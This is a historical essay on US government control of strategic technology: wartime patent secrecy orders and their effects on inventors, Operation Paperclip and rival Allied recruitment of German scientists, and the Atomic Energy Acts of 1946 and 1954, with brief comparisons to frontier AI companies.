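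Gross first examined whether companies and other patent owners returned to the fields in which they had received secrecy orders. For each owner, he calculated what share of its wartime applications in a field the government had made secret. He then compared whether owners with high and low shares obtained any patents in that field before and after the war. All of these owners had patented in the field before 1940 and had received at least one secrecy order there.

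The table shows how many percentage points the chance of patenting in a field changes when the share of an owner's applications under secrecy orders rises from none to all. For an owner with half of its applications under secrecy orders, the effect would be half as large.

| Patent owners | 1946–1950 | 1951–1955 | 1956–1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −27 | −30 | −25 |
| Without an OSRD contract | −40 | −38 | −26 |
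| Fewer than 20 patents before 1940 | −67 | −65 | −40 |
| With an OSRD contract | +12 | +9 | +3 |

Patent owners without OSRD contracts tended to leave the affected fields, especially small owners, and some stopped patenting altogether. The effect was largest among those whose earlier patents had all been in one area of technology, who had the fewest alternatives. For OSRD contractors, the estimated effect is too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

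Patent records alone cannot show whether these companies stopped inventing or kept their inventions as trade secrets. Gross leans towards thinking they stopped inventing, because he would expect a switch to trade secrets to be strongest among large firms. Falling military demand after the war might also have driven companies out of these fields, but the contractors, who had worked directly on military research, did not show the same decline.

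### A missing generation of inventions

Gross then asked whether secrecy slowed down other inventors who might have built on the hidden work, by checking whether later patents cited the secret ones. A simple comparison would mislead, because officials had chosen unusually important inventions to keep secret. These patents eventually received more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents of the same kind and year.

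He therefore used the date of filing. An invention filed in 1940 could be secret for five years, but one filed in 1945 was secret for only a few months. The comparison, within the same classes of technology, was:

effect = (secret − not secret, filed in 1945) − (secret − not secret, filed in 1940)

Among owners without OSRD contracts, the chance that a secret patent was ever cited, relative to other patents, was 13 percentage points higher for those filed in 1945 than for those filed in 1940. The 1945 patents were kept secret for less time, so shorter secrecy went with more later invention. Patents that officials had considered but not restricted showed no such pattern, which suggests that the secrecy orders made the difference. The effect came from citations by other inventors rather than from owners citing their own earlier work, as one would expect if secrecy had stopped information from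 spreading.

Gross found evidence of harm only among inventors outside the government's research network. He found no effect among OSRD contractors, who could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. When he analysed contractors and others together, the difference between early and late patents was not statistically significant.

The Patent Office began printing citations only in 1947, so Gross checked the result by counting how often later titles used terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. New terms from secret patents filed in 1943 and 1944 spread more widely, relative to other new terms, than those from secret patents filed in 1940.

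Most of the lost citations would have come from patents filed three or four years after the secret invention. The difference faded in later years. Gross concludes that a generation of follow-on inventions was missing, but that inventors did not permanently forget the hidden work.

Secrecy also seems to have kept some products off the market. Gross searched five DuPont catalogues published between 1938 and 1956 for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from patents that officials had never considered for secrecy appeared in a given catalogue. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 there was no significant difference between the two groups. The evidence comes from one company, and other firms may have sold products that did the same job.

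The effect on the whole economy is uncertain. The fields with the most secrecy orders were growing quickly before and after the war, so the total loss may have been small. Gross had no similar, unaffected fields to test this against.

### Did the secrets stay secret?

To see whether the hidden inventions leaked, Gross searched for the same new words in the full text of patents that were not secret and in Google's collection of scanned books. Until 1945, words from secret patents were no more common than words from other wartime patents. They then became much more common and stayed so for at least ten years, as one would expect if the orders had kept the technology out of print until the government lifted them.

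Besides issuing the secrecy orders, the government classified its own research, and it began publishing some of that research before the mass cancellation of the orders in November. On 14 August 1945, for example, OSRD and the armed services released the story of radar, as Picker recounts. Some of the new vocabulary would therefore have appeared that year even without any change at the Patent Office. The test also measures only what reached print. The Soviet Union learned about the bomb from people who worked on it, and a search of books and patents would not have detected that.

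Gross's two findings together make a reasonable case that secrecy orders can keep inventions hidden from the public for several years, but that they harm inventors without government contracts. The findings do not show whether the secrecy was worth that harm, because nobody knows what Germany or Japan would have done with the information.

### Congress makes the power permanent

At the meeting in August 1945, representatives of several agencies worried that making the secrecy orders permanent would lead inventors to hide their work and slow technical progress. But the government still wanted to protect atomic energy and other military technology, and the wartime power to issue the orders was due to lapse with the national emergency, which formally ended in 1952.

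Congress replaced the wartime law with the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which kept the earlier restrictions and penalties but gave inventors a means of appeal. The act also limited secrecy orders to renewable one-year terms, whereas wartime orders had no expiry date.

The Patent Office has used the permanent power much more sparingly. Between 2005 and 2015 it issued 1,171 orders on 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000, compared with one in 25 during the war. Most orders cover inventions developed with government support, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2016). The armed forces request most orders. In fiscal 2024 the Navy and Air Force accounted for nearly four-fifths of the new orders listed by the federation.

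In 2012, after members of the House of Representatives raised the idea, the Patent Office asked for comments on extending secrecy orders to inventions important to the country's economic security. Industry and legal associations objected that the change would discourage research or drive it out of the American patent system, much as officials had feared in 1945.

The number of orders in force has nevertheless grown, because agencies can keep renewing old ones. It stood at 5,680 at the end of fiscal 2016. The video *Your patent sucks* gives a more recent figure of 6,543 and counts 18 new orders in fiscal 2025 on private inventors without government funding.

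## Operation Paperclip and its rivals, 1945–1959

In 1945 the US government wanted German engineers as well as German inventions. German engineers had built the V-2, a ballistic missile with about 18 times the thrust of any rocket that the United States, Britain or the Soviet Union had produced. The American programme to hire them began as Operation Overcast and became Operation Paperclip. The Soviet Union, Britain and France had their own programmes, and the four governments competed for many of the same people.

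### Choosing whom to take

By early 1943 the German government was recalling scientists and engineers from the front to work on weapons. Werner Osenberg, who headed its defence research association, kept a list of those with acceptable politics. In March 1945 a Polish laboratory technician at Bonn University found pieces of the list in a toilet, and it reached the Americans through British intelligence. Major Robert Staver of the US Army's Ordnance Corps used it to draw up his own list of rocket experts to capture and question. He put Wernher von Braun, a leader of the V-2 team at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast, at the top.

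Von Braun and many of his colleagues chose to surrender to the Americans. One of them later explained that they despised the French, feared the Soviets and doubted the British could afford them.

Staver had meant only to interview the engineers, but on 22 May 1945 he forwarded a telegram to the War Department urging it to bring 100 of the 400 German scientists in American custody to the United States. The telegram argued that they would be useful in the war against Japan.

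Later lists covered a much wider range of fields. The Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency's *Objective List of German and Austrian Scientists* (1947) has 1,600 names, including experts on jet engines, chemical weapons, crystal clocks and car bodies. Some of the experts, including a parachute specialist at Wright Field in Ohio, were already in the United States.

### Short contracts for the war with Japan

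The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, approved Overcast in July 1945. According to Hunt's *Secret Agenda* (1991), a fiercely critical history of the programme, its stated purpose was to use German and Austrian scientists to help shorten the war with Japan. It covered only a few "chosen, rare minds", excluded war criminals and required the recruits to go home afterwards. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, still worried that the military might bring in men accused of war crimes. Hunt writes that the programme went ahead because of the war with Japan.

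The programme was also meant to support postwar military research, and this became its only aim when Japan surrendered in August, before any of von Braun's group had crossed the Atlantic. That month Colonel Holger Toftoy of the Ordnance Corps offered the rocket engineers one-year contracts, and 127 accepted. Von Braun and six others landed at Boston in September. The Army put the group to work at Fort Bliss in Texas and White Sands in New Mexico.

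The Joint Chiefs gave the programme to a new body, the Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency (JIOA). According to the National Archives' *Records of the Secretary of Defense (RG 330)*, the intelligence branches of the Army, Navy and air force each had a representative on it, as did the State Department, and its staff were military intelligence officers. The staff compiled a dossier on each recruit, applied the programme's rules and dealt with British officers running a similar scheme. The services that wanted to employ the Germans therefore largely decided who was acceptable.

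Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Project Paperclip* dates the name change to March 1946 and attributes it to protests against the military's use of former enemies. Other accounts put it in November 1945, after the first code name leaked. The new name came from the paper clips that officers attached to the files of the people they most wanted.

### Keeping experts from the Soviet Union

Denial means taking or holding experts so that a rival cannot have them, and the US Army practised it before it became official policy. In the spring of 1945 American troops occupied parts of Saxony and Thuringia that the Soviet Union was due to take over on 1 July. Before leaving, the Americans ordered scientists and technicians there to move west with their families. In one order, issued in the town of Bitterfeld, they gave people a day's notice and told them to bring only what they could carry.

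By 1947 the evacuation had moved an estimated 1,800 experts and 3,700 relatives, most of whom never worked for the United States. *Physicists as reparations?* (Hagmann, 2023) describes a group of 400 scientists whom the Army took from Jena, home of the optics company Carl Zeiss, to the small town of Heidenheim. Only a few received American job offers. The evacuees demanded compensation, and in November 1947 the American military government held a conference on their claims and on whether the evacuation had broken the laws of war. The evacuees received 69.5 million Reichsmarks in 1948, shortly before a currency reform wiped out much of the money's value.

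Morgan (1946), in the newspaper article *U.S., British battle Russians in sinister ‘game’ for scientists*, reported from Berlin in February that the Western Allies and the Soviet Union had been struggling over top German scientists for months, more like enemies than allies.

American officials in the US zone of Germany tried to keep scientists away from Soviet recruiters by offering them jobs in the United States, reopening laboratories and issuing extra rations. The CIA's *German Scientists* (1950), an internal memo, judged the effort "almost a complete failure". It blamed the lack of a firm policy and the difficulty of getting Germans through American immigration rules.

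On 17 July 1946 General Joseph McNarney, the American commander in Europe, recommended abandoning the general plan of denial inside the American zones and instead moving the militarily important scientists out of Germany with their families. The Joint Chiefs of Staff replied in a telegram, which the State Department later published, that the government was considering expanding Paperclip to keep German skills from other countries as well as use them, raising the limit to 1,000 Germans in the United States at a time, letting them stay longer, and allowing their families to join them. They told McNarney to keep the listed scientists under the closest surveillance he could manage until the government decided.

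President Truman approved the expansion on 3 September 1946. A year earlier, the military had justified each recruit by what he could do for the United States. Now it could also recruit someone solely because of what he might do for the Soviet Union.

### From military custody to citizenship

Longer stays created a legal problem, because the recruits had come without visas and were in military custody. Hagmann follows one of them, the electrical engineer Hans Ziegler, who joined the Army Signal Corps laboratories at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, in 1947. An officer reported regularly on his work and behaviour, and investigators checked his private letters. In May 1949 the Army sent Ziegler with an escort to Niagara Falls, where he crossed into Canada and re-entered the United States, which allowed officials to legalise his residence. Other recruits did the same through the US consulate in Ciudad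 Juárez, Mexico. Ziegler became a permanent resident in 1952 and a citizen in 1954.

As the recruits' legal position improved, the government lost its hold over them. Kurt Lehovec, a Czech semiconductor physicist at Fort Monmouth, asked to leave government work because industry paid much better, and the Sprague Electric Company hired him in 1952. In 1959 he devised a way to electrically separate the components on a single piece of semiconductor, an important step towards the integrated circuit, so the country still benefited from having recruited him.

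### How many people came

The usual figure for Paperclip is about 1,600 people, but sources disagree about whether that includes the scientists' families. Schumm, on History.com, counts roughly 1,600 scientists, plus their families. *Post-World War II Recruitment of German Scientists*, a 1995 staff memo for the federal Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, counts at least 1,600 scientists and dependants together, up to the early 1970s.

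The National Archives holds personnel files on more than 1,500 people, though not von Braun's, which it never received. Hagmann found 1,704 names in the collection but warns that some never left Europe. He puts the number of specialists who arrived by the end of 1952 at 642, and cites the historian Michael Neufeld's estimate of about 900 from Germany and Austria. The number of German and Austrian experts who moved may therefore have been well below 1,600. The 127 rocket engineers who accepted Toftoy's contracts were about 8% of 1,600 and 14% of Neufeld's estimate.

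### Recruits the military did not need

The aim of keeping scientists from rival countries made some people worth recruiting even if they were of little use to the United States. In an undated memo, the CIA wrote that German atomic scientists could be of little help to the United States but might contribute materially to a foreign programme.

Leslie Groves, who still ran the Manhattan Project, would not employ them in any case. When officials considered bringing over Otto Hahn, a co-discoverer of fission, in November 1946, Groves wrote that foreign physicists should have no contact with the atomic programme, because seeing or discussing it would put its secrets at risk. He did not object to their settling in the country to do other work.

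Groves's policy may have made denial harder, since the Americans could not offer nuclear scientists the work they knew best. A scientist named Schintlmeister, whom the CIA listed among those working in the Soviet Union, visited the American zone after the 1946 expansion to recruit others. American officials could not find a firm job to offer him. They considered kidnapping him and planned to compromise him in the eyes of the Soviet authorities, but he went back to the Soviet Union.

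The programme continued under other names, including Project 63, which a memo in the files of the CIA (1951) calls a denial programme. Some of its targets had not served the Nazi state. A secret list from 1949, which Hagmann reproduces, names Austrians whom the US government wanted to keep from returning to Austria "at all costs", because Vienna lay within the Soviet zone. They included the physicists Lise Meitner, who had fled the Nazis, and Erwin Schrödinger.

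Finding work for people recruited on these grounds was not easy. In *Employment of German Specialists* (1951), the director of the Joint Intelligence Objectives Agency told the CIA that he had written to an association of independent schools about placing scientists in teaching, and asked for other ideas. Editha Karl-Kroupa, a chemist who specialised in radioactive elements, arrived in June 1953 and lived in a New York hotel while the agency wrote to more than 20 large corporations on her behalf. She started at Monsanto in January 1954.

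The quality of recruits may also have fallen. The commandant of the Air Force's School of Aviation Medicine wrote in 1951 that the Germans who came in 1949 were generally less competent than the first group. He was describing a single institution, but a decline seems likely when an agency has already hired the people it most wanted and starts hiring others mainly to keep them from someone else.

### The ban on active Nazis

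Schumm describes the condition on Truman's approval as a ban on Nazi Party members and active supporters, while the advisory committee's staff describe it as a policy of keeping out "ardent Nazis". Hagmann writes that, in practice, party membership alone did not disqualify anyone. Investigators had to judge how committed a recruit had been.

American officials had warnings about the rocket engineers from the start. Walter Jessel, a German Jew serving in the US Army, vetted the Peenemünde team in the summer of 1945. The historian Brian Crim argues in *Wernher von Braun's "Rocket Team" and America's Military-Industrial Complex* (Library of Social Science) that the early reports were remarkably accurate about the engineers' arrogance, duplicity and ideology.

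The conflict worsened when recruits began applying to immigrate, because the State and Justice Departments now had a say. In March 1948 Bosquet Wev, the Navy captain who directed the JIOA, complained to the State Department. He agreed with officials who thought that Nazism should no longer be a serious security consideration because Communism was a far greater threat, and that continuing to worry about Nazism was "beating a dead Nazi horse".

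In a memo that April he added that most German scientists had belonged to the Nazi Party or a related organisation, but that with very few exceptions they had joined because of pressures that affected every German. He also argued that further delay might drive them into Soviet hands.

Wev had a point about membership, since a party card alone was weak evidence of what someone had done. But his argument about the Soviet Union was too broad, because it would have justified admitting any useful scientist, however serious the crimes in his file.

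The rules left much to judgement, as the case of Hubertus Strughold, a leading aviation doctor, shows. An intelligence report of April 1947 inferred from his successful career under Hitler that he must have been in full accord with Nazism, but his colleagues called him politically indifferent or anti-Nazi. Wev's agency gave him a security certificate in September 1948. Staff of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found the standard troubling, but wanted more research before drawing conclusions about the programme's scientists.

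*Secret Agenda* makes the more serious charge that JIOA officers altered scientists' records to get them past the ban. A Justice Department report that the government long kept secret also describes how recruiters got around Truman's order, according to the Press Herald.

Two of the worst cases came from the underground V-2 factory near Nordhausen, which used slave labour. Georg Rickhey described himself on his American forms as its wartime general manager. He arrived at Wright Field in July 1946, while the US Army listed him as wanted for murder. His job was to translate 42 boxes of the factory's documents, which Army war crimes investigators were looking for. In 1947 the Army arrested him and sent him back to Germany, where an American military tribunal tried and acquitted him.

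Arthur Rudolph, the factory's operations director, told American investigators in 1947 that he had attended the hanging of prisoners accused of sabotage. He stayed in the United States until 1984, when he left after the Justice Department investigated his part in the persecution of prisoners. The government had held important evidence against him for 37 years, so his case is hard to explain as a failure to discover what a recruit had done.

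### The Soviet round-up of October 1946

Seven weeks after Truman approved the expansion of Paperclip, the Soviet Union moved more German specialists in one day than the American programme did in all its years. Until then, Soviet engineers had studied the V-2 inside Germany. Their organisation in Thuringia employed more than 700 Soviet specialists and at least 5,000 Germans. Its German head was Helmut Gröttrup, an expert on missile control. The Soviets had recruited him from American-held territory in 1945 by offering him his own design office.

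The Allies had agreed at Potsdam to ban weapons development in Germany, so this work could not stay there indefinitely. In May 1946 the Soviet government ordered the design offices and 2,000 German specialists moved to the Soviet Union by the end of the year.

The operation, now known as Osoaviakhim, began before dawn on 22 October. Officers with interpreters and armed soldiers went to the specialists' homes and told them to pack. The engineer Fritz Karl Preikschat recalled that they had a key to his flat and searched the toilet for an escape hatch before letting him use it. The Soviets had 92 freight trains ready and took 2,552 specialists and 4,008 relatives. More than half the specialists went to the aviation ministry. The Western Allies protested but could not get the Soviet representatives to agree that the Germans had gone unwillingly.

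The United States had also ordered families out of their homes in 1945, but the Germans who went to America had generally signed contracts first. Most of the people on the Soviet trains had no contract even after they arrived, but they lived well by Soviet standards. Gröttrup earned 7,000 roubles a month and had a chauffeur, while Boris Chertok, a senior Soviet engineer who supervised some of the Germans, earned 3,000. Most of the Germans in the Soviet Union returned to Germany before 1954, and nearly all had left by 1958.

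### Britain's list of 1,500

Britain was more cautious in public. In December 1945 Sir Stafford Cripps, the trade minister, told Parliament that the government would recruit a strictly limited number of Germans, in fields where Germany had held a temporary lead (Hansard, 1945). The following March he repeated that they had to be "politically unobjectionable" and would be strictly supervised (Hansard, 1946).

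British officials secretly planned Operation Surgeon, which concentrated on aeronautics. They listed 1,500 scientists and technicians to remove from Germany "whether they like it or not". Officials feared that these people could otherwise help the Soviet Union build the world's best long-range bomber force. Of those Britain relocated in 1946 and 1947, 100 chose to work for Britain.

Many of the scientists had already offered their services to the Commonwealth, Sweden, Switzerland or South America, and saw the Soviet Union as a last resort if they could find no work in Germany or elsewhere in the West. The Allies' restrictions on German research thus made it more likely that they would go to the Soviet Union. British officials recognised this and proposed to encourage peaceful research in their zone as well as to employ Germans abroad. Cassidy (2019), in *Technological reparations in the aftermath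 of World War II*, describes how British support helped German scientists in the zone to revive old institutes and found new ones.

### What the rocket engineers contributed

The United States got the best people and material from the V-2 programme. More than 500 of its leading engineers surrendered to the Americans, who also removed about 100 completed missiles and 15 tons of documents before Soviet specialists reached the factory.

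The Army kept von Braun's group together. In 1950 it moved him and more than 130 other Paperclip recruits to Redstone Arsenal in Huntsville, Alabama, where they developed the Redstone and Jupiter missiles. The group joined NASA in 1960 and became the core of the centre that built the Saturn rockets for the Moon landings. Douglas O'Reagan writes in his history *Taking Nazi Technology* that von Braun's part in the Saturn V "seems to have been crucial", a passage Malone quotes in *Book Review*.

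The Soviet Union, by contrast, deported 302 German rocket specialists and split them among several sites. They were most useful in October 1947, when the first two V-2s the Soviets launched flew about 200 km but missed their targets by 30 km and 180 km. Two of the Germans, Kurt Magnus and Johannes Hoch, were instrumental in solving the problem, and all 13 who attended the tests received a bonus of 15,000 roubles.

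After that the Germans' influence faded. The Soviet authorities would not let them see Soviet missile designs, for political and security reasons. Gröttrup's team proposed an improved V-2, but the Soviet designer Sergei Korolev had a competing project and opposed it. No Germans attended the tests of the R-1, the Soviet copy of the V-2, in September 1948. The government gathered most of the rocket group on an island northwest of Moscow, and by 1951 they were spending much of their time on sport, gardening and reading.

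The Soviet Union beat the United States to the first satellite, launching Sputnik in 1957, about a decade after it had stopped relying on its German engineers. The comedian Bob Hope joked that "their German rocket scientists were better than our German rocket scientists". Chertok, who took part in the Soviet programme, said the rocket that launched Sputnik owed nothing to German designs. Some German historians disagree and point to similarities between later Soviet rockets and the Germans' studies, though their evidence is weak. The historian Asif Siddiqi takes a middle view, that German technology and engineers were an essential catalyst in the early years.

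The two countries also started from different positions. The Soviet Union had its own capable rocket designers, including Korolev, and wanted to learn what the Germans knew and then do without them. It seems to have learned enough after about two years of working beside them. The United States made the Germans a permanent part of its programme and benefited for much longer, but Sputnik suggests that a country with good engineers did not need to keep them.

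### Documents without people

The Allies collected documents on a far larger scale than they recruited people. According to O'Reagan, the American programme screened about 3 billion pages from German factories and institutes and selected tens of millions for reports that anyone could buy. American teams also microfilmed whatever they could find in the German patent office.

Most of the patent office material went unused. In 1947 an American committee overseeing the collection reported "hundreds of tons of undigested data" in four countries. Cassidy adds that many reels of microfilm had no index, so nobody read them. British centres that processed the documents estimated that perhaps 5% of any batch had real value to industry.

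O'Reagan's explanation is that much of the knowledge was tacit. He quotes Robert Oppenheimer, who said in 1948 that the best way to send information is to "wrap it up in a person". Although the Allies had complete control of occupied Germany, they repeatedly found that reports were not enough. To use a German process, they had to work with the Germans who knew it, often for a long time. American chemical firms had the same trouble with the German patents that the US government confiscated in the First World War.

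Another possible explanation is that much of the technology was not worth copying. O'Reagan's *Science, Technology, and Know-How* (2014), the dissertation behind the book, gives plenty of evidence for this. American companies sent experts to tour German plants for two or three months. Many had expected Germany to be ahead and were disappointed to find that American methods were usually as good or better. The magazine *American Machinist* complained that fewer than one in ten reports contained anything useful. Some experts wrote very short reports or none at all, which would have made the results look poorer than they were.

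The agency in charge of the investigations thought the government and industry might gain 1,000 times what it had spent, but it was defending its own work. Companies had a reason to understate the benefits, since admitting that a German process was better could embarrass them or help competitors. O'Reagan considers this a minor factor because the disappointment was so widespread.

Fields in which Germany did lead, such as rocketry and parts of chemistry, provide a fairer test of tacit knowledge. The Soviet V-2 tests fit O'Reagan's argument, since two experienced Germans helped to correct a fault that the launch team had been unable to fix. France's methods also support it. France placed students in German laboratories and factories to learn beside the experts, and brought German specialists to French firms. According to a summary of O'Reagan's work by the Consortium for History of Science,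 Technology and Medicine (2021), this was fruitful, whereas the British and Americans found their own reports fairly ineffective. French industry may also have had more to learn, so the method probably does not explain all of the difference.

Equipment had the same limitation. The Soviet Union dismantled entire German buildings and shipped them home, but, according to Cassidy, many stayed in pieces for lack of blueprints.

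Germany kept the knowledge in the documents that were copied, and West Germany was an economic and scientific power again within about a decade. Losing people was more worrying. In 1947 Werner Kliefoth, a nuclear physicist and the mayor of Heidenheim, wrote that Germany could rebuild its dismantled factories but could not replace lost scientific talent. Even this loss was partly temporary, because some recruits later went home.

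### Experts from a defeated country

In Paperclip, often cited as an example of a government acquiring a technology by acquiring its experts, the US government's powers over those experts came from military victory. It could order families to leave town, hold engineers in custody, read their letters and jail scientists who refused to answer questions. The companies and institutes that had employed the experts could do little about it, and the German state that had paid for most of the weapons research no longer existed.

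Courts will enforce a domestic AI company's property rights and contracts, and its researchers can resign. Paperclip is therefore almost no guide to whether a government could seize such a company, but it is a better guide to hiring. German engineers had strong reasons to accept one-year contracts in Texas in 1945, when their country was in ruins and the Allies had banned weapons research there. Rival employers offer AI researchers very high pay, so their position is closer to Lehovec's in 1952, when he left the Army for a better salary.

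Denial is easier to imagine today, when a government might try to stop foreign researchers from leaving or from joining a rival's programme. In 1950 the CIA considered a proposal by officials for new controls to keep German scientists from moving abroad. It concluded that such controls could achieve little unless the scientists also had good work and good pay where the Americans wanted them.

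## The government monopoly on atomic energy and its loosening, 1946–1979

During the war the Army controlled atomic research through contracts, secrecy rules and emergency powers, which suited a temporary project better than a permanent one. In 1946 Congress replaced them with a statute that gave a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, control of nearly the whole field. The American government has never taken over another technology so completely in peacetime. It kept its monopoly on power reactors for eight years and on nuclear fuel for eighteen. The secrecy rules Congress set are still law, although a small magazine showed in 1979 how hard they were to enforce.

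### Soldiers or civilians

The War Department began planning for peacetime control in 1944. The Army helped draft the first bill, which Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson sponsored in the autumn of 1945. Its supporters hoped to pass it quickly. The May-Johnson bill implied military control of the agency it would create, according to *Controlling the Atom*, a history written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Mazuzan and Walker 1984).

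Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer found the bill acceptable, but many scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge did not. They had put up with military control during the war and saw no reason for it in peacetime. They also objected to the penalties for security violations, which Gosling gives as ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that some of them thought "nationalization of atomic research" would be a fatal error and talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

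Senator Arthur Vandenberg held up the bill, and President Truman withdrew his support before the end of November. On 20 December Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that McMahon's first version represented the views of the Manhattan Project scientists. Groves opposed it because he thought its security provisions were weak and wanted the armed forces to keep custody of the weapons. After a spy case in February 1946, Congress changed the secrecy provisions, according to the American Physical Society. The Senate passed the bill on 1 June, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

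The final law was a compromise. Five full-time civilian commissioners ran the agency, but a serving officer headed its weapons division. A committee of Army and Navy representatives could object to the commission's decisions on military matters, and either service's secretary could take the objection to the president. The commission could make bombs only with the president's consent, which had to be renewed at least once a year. Congress, which had known almost nothing about the wartime project, set up an 18-member joint committee and required the commission to keep that committee "fully and currently informed".

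### What the government owned

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* treated uranium ore differently from "fissionable material", meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else the commission added to the list. The commission owned all fissionable material in the country, including any made in future, and had to compensate previous owners. Possessing such material without permission became a crime 60 days after the act took effect. The commission could distribute it to researchers and hospitals, but never enough to make a bomb.

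Private owners could keep ore, but once it was mined, nobody could transfer it without a licence. The commission could also force owners to sell ore or the land that contained it.

The act made it illegal for anyone except the commission to produce fissionable material or own a plant that could. The only exception was for research equipment too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. A violation carried up to five years in prison, or death if the offender had meant to injure the United States and the jury recommended it. Companies could still run the commission's plants under contract, as General Electric did at Hanford.

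The rules on civilian use were almost as strict. Before licensing any industrial use of atomic energy, the commission had to report on its likely social, political, economic and international effects. The president then sent the report to Congress, which had 90 days to consider it. Even then, the commission could not license a private activity that produced fissionable material as a by-product, except for research. A reactor running on ordinary or lightly enriched uranium makes plutonium, so this clause ruled out the most obvious kind of private power station.

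If the government took property under the act, the commission decided how much to pay. An owner who thought the amount too low received half of it and could sue for the rest.

### Secret from the moment it exists

The act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material and generating power from it. The commission could remove information from the category if it decided that publication would be safe.

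Officials normally make information secret by classifying it, but under the 1946 definition, information on these subjects was secret until officials released it, whoever had produced it. The historian Alex Wellerstein calls this information "born secret". In *How nuclear information has been hidden*, a review of Wellerstein's book on nuclear secrecy, Harris (2021) points out that even scientists in allied countries could in principle break the rule. American scientists could break it without knowing, because the list of what was useful for weapons was secret.

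The penalties depended on intent. Anyone who disclosed or acquired Restricted Data to injure the United States could be sentenced to death or life imprisonment if the jury recommended it. Doing so to help a foreign country carried up to 20 years. Disclosing the data with "reason to believe" that it would be used for either purpose carried up to ten. Scientists had protested against the ten-year sentences in the May-Johnson bill, but the law that established civilian control allowed harsher ones, including death.

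Harris describes how the commission later secretly extended the category beyond weapons to information that might harm its own position. This included details of experiments in which scientists had injected terminally ill patients with plutonium without their consent.

### Section 11 and the vacuum pump

Patents were a problem for this system because the Patent Office publishes every patent it grants, and wartime secrecy orders had only delayed publication. Section 11 of the act instead abolished patent rights wherever they conflicted with the government's monopoly.

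Newman and Miller explained the act's patent section in *Patents and Atomic Energy*, the year after Congress passed it. They were not neutral, since James Newman had been counsel to the Senate committee that wrote the bill. The act barred patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, and revoked existing ones with compensation. Patents on inventions that also had other uses lost their force only for the atomic uses.

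Their example was the high-vacuum pump, which helps separate uranium-235 and also has ordinary industrial uses. To illustrate the rule, suppose a company patented a pump before 1946 and customers buy 1,000 a year, 200 for the commission's uranium plants and 800 for other factories.

For the 800, nothing changes. A rival that makes one without permission infringes the patent, and the owner can sue. For the other 200, the owner has no patent rights. Newman and Miller expected the commission to go on buying from the owner or its licensees in most cases, but it could license a rival to make the pumps instead. If the rival supplied 150 of them, the owner could not stop it. The owner could only ask the commission's Patent Compensation Board for payment. The main factor would be the royalties that the owner could otherwise have earned:

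lost royalties = 150 pumps × $40 = $6,000 a year

The board also had to consider how much of the invention federal money had paid for, which could reduce the award. If the company had patented the pump after the act, it would never have had any rights over the 200. It could still have applied for an award, but the commission would have been free to refuse.

Newman and Miller admitted that the boundary would be hard to draw, because the act applied to any device "used in" production, which could include a hammer or a stepladder at Oak Ridge. They also wrote that it would be very hard to set royalties for untried devices in an unknown field.

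The section treated other inventions more leniently. A patent on a civilian atomic device remained valid, but the commission could make its owner license it to others for a reasonable royalty. Researchers in nuclear science could build and use patented equipment without permission. Inventors had to report anything useful for bombs or fissionable material to the commission within 60 days, unless they had already applied for a patent.

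The commission's later treatment of Fermi's group and other claimants does not support Newman and Miller's description of these terms as "painstakingly fair and even generous".

### Why Congress agreed

Some of the most conservative members of Congress, who had opposed big government throughout their careers, championed the monopoly. Mazuzan and Walker attribute the broad support to the legacy of the Manhattan Project and to fear of the Soviet Union. Congress wanted to keep the American lead in atomic weapons until an acceptable system of international control existed.

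Despite these fears, members still defended private property. The House replaced the Senate's patent section with one that contained no secrecy provisions, although the House also voted for the death penalty for disclosing Restricted Data. An eleven-member Senate committee had drafted the Senate's section, and the Senate had passed it unanimously, but a former assistant patent commissioner told a House committee that it came straight from the Soviet constitution. The Senate's version prevailed.

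The opponents were weak because hardly anyone owned anything that the act would take. The government had paid for the plants and already owned them, so much of the act transferred property from one federal agency to another. Newman and Miller argued that public money had, "beyond any possible argument", paid for the whole technology. This was an exaggeration because Fermi's group had made its discovery in Rome without American help, but few others had a similar claim. The large companies in the field were contractors who kept their contracts.

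American Marconi had its own stations and patents to defend, and had opposed the Navy's radio monopoly much more strongly. Frontier AI companies resemble American Marconi more than they resemble the Manhattan Project's contractors, because private investors paid for most of what they own. A law like the 1946 act would give them much more reason to resist and would require the government to pay much more compensation.

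### The Soviet bomb and the pressure to share

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, ending the American monopoly on the weapon. But the test initially made the U.S. government less willing to share the technology with industry. The commission put more effort into weapons, and civilian reactors remained a low priority.

David Lilienthal, the commission's first chairman, resigned in February 1950 and attacked the law he had administered. He wrote in *Collier's* magazine that June that no Soviet industry was "more completely owned by the state" than America's atomic industry. That summer his friend Charles Thomas of the Monsanto Chemical Company offered to build reactors at the company's expense. Monsanto would sell electricity to the public and plutonium to the government, which needed more of it for bombs. In January 1951 the commission announced that it would give security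 clearances to some companies' engineers and let them study its reactor data.

The case for private reactors grew stronger in 1953, mainly because of international rivalry. The United States had plenty of conventional fuel and would probably not need nuclear electricity for at least a generation. But Britain was making progress, and officials feared that the Soviet Union would win prestige by building power stations first. The Soviet test of a thermonuclear device that August also made President Eisenhower more eager to speak about the arms race. In December he proposed to the United Nations that the nuclear powers give nuclear material to an international agency, which would put it to peaceful use. Two months later he asked Congress to change the 1946 act.

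### Licences, insurance and fuel

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly on reactors by allowing private companies to own and run them under licence from the commission. George Norris, a lawyer for the joint committee, copied the act's licensing provisions almost word for word from the Federal Communications Act of 1934, the law on radio licences. Congress had also chosen licensing over a government monopoly for radio.

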